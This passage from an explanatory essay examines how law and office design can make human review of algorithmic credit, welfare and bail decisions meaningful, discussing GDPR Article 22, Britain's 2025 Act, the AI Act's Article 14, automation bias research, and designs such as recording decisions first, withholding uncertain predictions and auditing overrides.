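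The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A month later, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that negotiations could begin only once the Parliament had adopted its own position. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it remain the law.

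### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It allows other significant automated decisions more freely, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

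In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said that human reviewers must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and consider other relevant factors as well as the output. An employee who routinely applies the recommendation does not meet this standard. Lord Sales suggested similar conditions for officials who use algorithms under a statutory discretion.

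The British test concerns what the reviewer does, whereas the CJEU's concerns how much the score affects the result. The two tests can lead to different results for the second bank. If its officers read every file carefully and could approve anyone, their involvement may be meaningful under the British test even though they refuse 95% of low scorers. Under the CJEU's approach, SCHUFA could still have made an automated decision about those applicants. The first bank should fail the British test if its officers only communicate what the cut-off requires. The third should pass easily if its officers let savings outweigh a score.

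The British definition also does not specify whether a credit agency's calculation can itself be a decision. A court that looked only at the lender's final step could recreate the gap that OQ faced, because the lender might involve a human and still be unable to explain the score. British courts may take the CJEU's judgment into account, but they do not have to follow it.

### Reviews that change nothing

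A bank that wanted to avoid these rules might hire people to approve whatever the score suggested. Under the British test, it would have to pass them off as real reviewers. An officer who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which makes careful review unlikely but does not prove deference. Training records and written reasons are weaker evidence, since a bank can produce both without letting officers disagree in practice.

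Nominal review should not help a bank under the CJEU's test if low scores still lead to refusal in almost all cases. But a bank can lower its reported refusal rate for low scorers by counting more scores as low. Suppose it refuses all 800 applicants who score below 300 and 80 of the 200 who score between 300 and 339. If it calls every score below 340 low, it can truthfully report refusing 88% of low scorers, which hides the 100% refusal rate below 300. A regulator should therefore ask for refusal rates at each level of the score.

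A bank could also approve a few small loans to low scorers so that its records show exceptions. A regulator could check whether officers are free to make exceptions when it matters by having the bank mix test files into their ordinary work, each combining a low score with a fact as strong as Ms Kern's savings. Officers who refuse all of these files are either excluding such facts or not reading them, and in both cases the score determines the outcome. The regulator should also find out what happens to officers who approve low scorers, since supervisors may overrule them, as some did at ICE.

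None of this evidence is available to an ordinary applicant. She sees only her own refusal, and a letter saying that an employee reviewed her file does not show that the employee read it. The GDPR helps her somewhat by requiring companies to show that they process personal data lawfully. If SCHUFA claims that banks do not draw strongly on its scores, it should have to produce evidence from the banks. Contract terms telling them to use their own judgement should not be enough.

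## Ways of preserving discretion and the evidence for them

The letter to the rejected borrower describes the usual remedy for a bad output, which is to let an employee override it. This protects applicants only if the employee can recognise a wrong output and is free and willing to override it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials stay free to depart from an output, and some also require that the human contribution be meaningful. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, promise that officials will catch its errors, and blame an official when one gets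 through. The company that sold the tool can escape responsibility in the same way.

Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 100 out of 1,000 disability claims, and officers catch 20 of these errors. Oversight has helped 20 people, but the department can truthfully tell the other 80 that an officer reviewed their files. The department might also never have bought the model if it had been unable to promise review when defending it. This last claim is the hardest part of Green's case to test, because nobody can observe what departments would have bought under different rules.

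Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using the model, the department would have to justify using an algorithm in disability decisions at all, and support any planned human review with empirical evidence. To gather that evidence, it might give officers test files that contain known errors. If they caught only 20 of every 100 errors, the department could not present their review as the safeguard. The department would then have to publish its justification and evidence and win approval through a democratic process.

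Defenders of human oversight can answer that it fails for reasons an employer can identify. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things, in amounts that vary with the context:

- **Causal power:** she can change what happens. An ICE officer whose supervisor overrules every release lacks it.
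- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system, the case and the effects of stepping in. A bank employee who cannot find out what went into a score does not.
- **Self-control:** she can direct her own attention and actions. A reviewer on her 200th file of the day may have lost it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what the role requires. A judge who mainly wants to avoid bad headlines does not.

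Each failure needs a different remedy, so a finding that oversight failed in one office does not show that it fails everywhere. But the list describes what an overseer needs without showing that offices can provide it. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes it as a common mistake to assume that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops rather than measured decisions, suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely, though no interface can change the intentions of someone with a conflicting interest.

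A stronger reply is that Green's test applies only to the new tool. If a department cannot prove that its officers catch the model's errors, it goes back to officers working alone, whose error rate nobody asked the public to approve. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm when they departed from it, while Allegheny County's screeners caught many faulty scores. These results fit Green's demand for evidence before adoption, but they also suggest that a department should hold its existing practice to the same standard.

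### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight, in more detail than most of the policies Green criticises. The European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, covers high-risk systems. These include software for credit scoring, sorting CVs and marking exams, according to the Commission's *AI Act*. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on outputs automatically.

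A power to override rules out one form of exclusion, in which software ends a case as soon as a score falls below a cut-off. It does not change what Clara does, because she already knows that she may override and thinks that she should not. She follows the recommendation on purpose, so she does not have automation bias in the article's sense. An officer with that bias follows the recommendation without noticing how little she has checked. A warning could help only the biased officer, and even that is doubtful. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

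Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it gives the right organisation the duty to make overseers aware of that bias. Workload, tiredness, training and accountability all affect automation bias, and the office that uses the system controls most of them. Yet the duty falls on the provider, which may do no more than print a warning in the manual. A separate article requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read this as requiring the office to make overseers aware of the bias as well.

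They also point out that the clause mentions only one kind of mistake. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to design a system that users distrust too much. Needless overrides would then harm both the office and the applicants.

Enforcement is harder still, because one bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased. Another officer might have made the same mistake without seeing an algorithm's output. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and time stamps showing how long each decision took. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds it hard to say when oversight counts as effective.

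These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, recruitment, migration and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the regulation's recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that legislators separated these changes from the wider package, which includes the disputed rewrite of GDPR Article 22, so that they could take effect in time. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities.

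Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 wording that Green surveyed, requires government departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they start using a system. The assessment places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide without an official. At the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. The published assessment resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but nobody outside the government has to approve it. The requirement of a human decision has the weakness Green describes, because an official can meet it by signing every recommendation.

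### What civil servants did with advice

The AI Act's drafters assumed that over-reliance is the main danger. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc 2022) tested this assumption in the Netherlands. In one experiment, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

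The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no special trust in the algorithm either, and no selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, the results may be worse once that alertness fades.

Because these experiments compare trust in algorithms with trust in human experts, they cannot show whether people trust both too much. Selective adherence is a separate problem, which a warning against over-reliance could make worse. An officer who follows harsh recommendations about minority claimants and overrides them for everyone else is exercising discretion freely. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory study by Green and Chen, which similarly found that people's selective use of risk scores often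 amplified existing biases. A rule that preserves officers' freedom to override recommendations therefore needs a way to check how they use it.

### Deciding before the output appears

An office can require an officer to record her own decision before the software shows her the output. This prevents the output from anchoring her initial decision, much as Judge Bennett proposed for sentencing, and leaves evidence of whether she changed it afterwards. Suppose an officer writes "grant" on Mr Hale's file, sees a recommendation to refuse, and refuses without giving any new reason. An ordinary record would show only that she and the model agreed, while this one also shows that she changed her mind. It doesn't show whether she weighed the recommendation, as Asha would, or deferred to it, as Clara would.

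People can also become too committed to a first judgement. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) reports from earlier research that people who are more confident in their initial decision are less likely to accept advice that contradicts it, whatever they think of the AI. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a confident officer may reject advice that would have corrected her. The paper also says that experts may start to ignore contradictory advice altogether if reconciling it with their own judgement takes too much work.

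In the earlier invented example, the model was right in 90% of ordinary cases and the official in 75%, so they disagreed in 30%. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to think through, 100 files take five extra hours. An official under pressure might enter any first answer and wait for the output. An office could discourage this by withholding the output in a random tenth of files, so that her first answer is sometimes final.

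### Showing a score without a recommendation

The Kentucky bail research suggests that a recommended action influences officials even when it tells them nothing new about the person. Leaving out the recommendation removes that influence and requires officials to decide how to respond to the risk. The Colorado child welfare trial gives this design some support, though it did not compare a score alone with a score accompanied by a recommendation.

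Giving officers only a score leads to inconsistent decisions, because each officer has to choose how much risk to accept. Two officers may agree that a man has a 30% chance of missing his hearing, and one may detain him while the other lets him go. If a department has a defensible view about how much risk to accept, applicants are better off with a published policy that they can challenge than with each officer's private threshold.

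### Withholding uncertain predictions

Software can also show officials its predictions only when it is fairly sure of them. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective abstention. They measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted probability, p, is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The office picks a threshold, and the software withholds any prediction whose entropy is at or above it. With a threshold of 0.9, officials would not see predictions between about 32% and 68%.

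This works best when the decision also turns at 50%, and many decisions do not. Take a judge who considers a bad release four times as harmful as a needless detention, and so releases people whose risk is at most 20%:

| Predicted risk | Entropy | Does the judge see it? | Her decision on the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | Yes | Clearly release |
| 20% | 0.72 | Yes | On the borderline |
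| 50% | 1.00 | No | Clearly detain |
| 90% | 0.47 | Yes | Clearly detain |

The software would leave her to decide alone in a case that the prediction makes easy, and would show her a prediction in the case where a small error matters most. An office that adopts abstention should therefore centre the withheld band on its own decision threshold. Even then, abstention won't protect someone like Mr Hale, because a model that has never received his hospital report can still give a 95% probability that he is fit for work.

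Sargeant and colleagues are more concerned with whose predictions are withheld. Lenders have less data about some communities, so predictions about them tend to be less certain. If predictions are withheld for 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of recent migrants, migrants will be sent four times as often to manual review, which is slower and varies more between loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act. They also question whether an unaided officer can do any better in these cases, since she also cannot know who will repay.

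They prefer selective friction, in which the officer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They think this is easier to defend in law because officers receive the same information in every case, though they say its effect on the quality of decisions is unknown. In an experiment using wildlife conservation data, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that people judged more accurately when they knew the system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. This is some evidence for withholding uncertain predictions instead, although the task involved no applicants who could be treated unequally.

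TeamRules, a program by Wolczynski and colleagues, decides when to withhold advice based on the official rather than the prediction. It learns from her past behaviour how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her, and advises her only when she is likely to accept. It also applies a penalty, which the office can adjust, each time it contradicts her. In tests on three real and two synthetic datasets, it improved combined performance over similar rule-based programs, but the tests used simulated people. In a real office, the design would give the least correction to the most stubborn officials, including those who are stubbornly wrong. It would also raise the measured rate of agreement by withholding advice that officials were likely to override, and an auditor might mistake the higher rate for deference.

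### Telling officials what the model left out

Software could also show the officer which facts an output already reflects. For Mr Hale's claim, the screen might show that the model used his earnings and treatment dates but not the doctor's letter, and that it has received nothing since 3 March. The officer could then check a new document against this list instead of guessing, which would make Lange's condition about novel evidence much easier to apply.

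A list of facts the model was not given differs from an explanation of why it reached its result. Sargeant and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept outputs, whether or not the outputs were correct. The list instead gives the officer reasons to look further. But it can mislead her if she treats everything on it as new information, because a model can infer some facts it was never given. The list also has to be short and specific to the file, or staff will stop reading it.

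A study of college advising provides evidence that staff can make good use of what a model lacks. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, 520 of 1,037 students who entered in 2016 received intensive advising. Software estimated how much support each student needed, and specially trained advisers reviewed degree plans and decided how to help. After four years, the advised students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher than the control group's, and they had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions to find significant benefits.

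That comparison tests the whole programme, so to find out what the advisers added, Schechtman and colleagues examined the logs of 5,269 meetings. In these meetings, five advisers chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. If two students have the same grades, test scores and family finances, the adviser knows nothing else about them, and counselling has no effect, then her decision to send only one of them to counselling should not help predict which will do better. For five types of intervention, the advisers' choices did help predict later grades or whether students stayed enrolled. From these results, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

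The word "plausibly" is important because the same pattern would appear if the help worked and advisers gave it out at random among similar students. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations. At their statistical threshold, about one in 20 tests would also pass by chance. The advisers' 1,888 written comments strengthen the case because they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that no administrative record contained.

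The original risk predictions were unavailable, so nobody could check when advisers had departed from them, and the study does not show that advisers were right to override the software. Few caseworkers share the advisers' advantages of meeting the same people repeatedly and making lower-stakes decisions. A poor suggestion about a timetable does much less damage than a wrongful detention. The finding best supports discretion over how to help someone, which a risk score does not determine anyway.

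### Asking for reasons on both sides

Most offices ask an officer for reasons only when she departs from an output. Following the output is therefore less work, and an officer who leans slightly towards granting a claim may refuse it to save time when the output recommends refusal. ICE's 2017 update placed this burden on officers who wanted to release low-risk people. An office could remove the imbalance by asking for equally full reasons whether the officer follows the output or departs from it.

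Suppose reasons take 15 minutes to write and officers override 100 of 1,000 outputs. Explaining only the overrides would take 25 hours, while explaining every decision would take 250. The office could instead pick one file in ten at random after the decision and require reasons only for those. This would also take 25 hours, but officers would be equally likely to have to give reasons whether they followed the output or overrode it. Refused applicants would still need an explanation, so the office could use sampling only for its internal checks.

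The evidence for equalizing the paperwork is indirect. Some of Allegheny County's screeners told researchers that they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, which suggests that the unequal workload has some effect. In Kentucky, however, the recommendation changed decisions even though a judge could explain a departure from it in two words on the telephone. Equal paperwork would not remove the fear of blame. It also would not guarantee honest reasons, because an officer can follow an output and then look for support in the file. Reasons that she records before she sees the output are harder to fabricate.

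### A second person when the officer and the model disagree

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them, though EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An office could spend less on second reviews by requiring them only when an officer wants to override the system.

The gain from a second review may be smaller than it looks. In the invented example, the model is right in 75% of the ordinary cases in which it and the official disagree. If a second official, who is also right 75% of the time, settles these cases independently, the office will review 30% of its ordinary files twice and decide no more of them correctly than if it had followed the model. If the second official sees the model's output, her view will not be independent. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias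 affects teams as well as individuals.

A second reader can do more good by answering a narrower question than by deciding Mr Hale's claim again. She could check whether the hospital report is genuine, whether it arrived after the model's data, and whether it concerns his ability to work. This would screen out hunches, which caused most of the harm in the earlier example, without requiring her to predict better than the model.

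### Judging overrides by their results

Managers often count overrides because they are easy to count. But a low count could mean either that the model is excellent or that staff have stopped reading files, and officials who know their overrides are being counted have a reason to agree with the model. Auditors should check whether the overrides turned out well.

For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps if officials are right in more than half of the cases they override. To estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 384 overrides. At the break-even point in the earlier example, the official overrode only 1.44% of outputs, so she would have to decide almost 27,000 cases to produce that many. An office can therefore use outcome audits to find out whether its overrides help overall, but rarely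 to find out which officers to trust.

Many outcomes also stay hidden. A department that refuses Mr Hale's claim may never learn whether he could have worked, and the bail researchers needed randomly assigned judges to get around the same problem. In other cases people disagree about what a correct result is. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a software provider requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software flags the result as unfair. Interviewing one more woman would have removed the flag, and an overseer might reasonably find nothing wrong. Whether the overseer is right depends on discrimination law, not on the provider's rule. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that only another legal procedure can establish whether a decision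 in court proceedings was correct.

### Discretion over the case and discretion over the rule

All these measures concern an officer deciding a single case. Other people also exercise discretion when they decide what the model predicts, where its threshold lies and which cases it covers. Allowing a department to stop using the model for every claim that includes a recent hospital report affects everyone in Mr Hale's position, whereas allowing an officer to grant his claim affects only him.

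The main argument for giving officers less freedom over single cases and institutions more control over their rules is that the knowledge behind a good override is often general. If 200 of 10,000 claims contain a late hospital report that the model leaves out, and officers act on half of them, 100 people lose an allowance because of who opened their file. A rule that sends all 200 files to an officer, without the model's output, deals with the omission in every case. Outsiders can also inspect the rule, and it leaves no room for hunches or stereotypes about who deserves an exception. The ministry Lord Reid described could build up its policy this way.

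Schechtman and colleagues raise the related possibility that institutions could systematically collect the kinds of information that advisers now discover for themselves. If hundreds of advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, a university could ask every student about them. This requires that the people who see individual cases have a way to get a rule changed. For example, a department could let any officer report a kind of fact that the model misses, and require an answer within a month.

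Control over rules is also more dangerous. No single ICE officer could have affected as many people as the update that removed the release recommendation everywhere on the same day. Green's requirement of public approval is meant for such decisions. It would at least have exposed the change, though a public that wanted more detention might have approved it. Departments that license their models have a further problem, because the supplier may control the settings.

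Critics of this approach can argue that people are owed consideration as individuals, and that a claimant who cannot pay his rent should not have to wait for a committee to amend a rule. English courts take a similar view when they require officials to be willing to consider any factor. Part of the answer is that officials can have a duty to consider someone's case without being free to decide it on impression. An officer could be required to read everything Mr Hale sends. She would have to set the recommendation aside whenever he offers a relevant fact that the model did not use, even one that no rule mentions, but she could not do so just because she finds him honest.

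This arrangement protects people with unusual facts better than people with ordinary ones. Suppose the model has used everything in a claimant's file, and the officer reads the same evidence differently. On the invented figures, the model will be right in three out of four such disagreements, so one in four of the claimants she would have approved will wrongly lose the allowance. They could appeal to someone who decides afresh without seeing the model's output, but that helps only those who appeal, and Medicare Advantage patients left most denials unchallenged.
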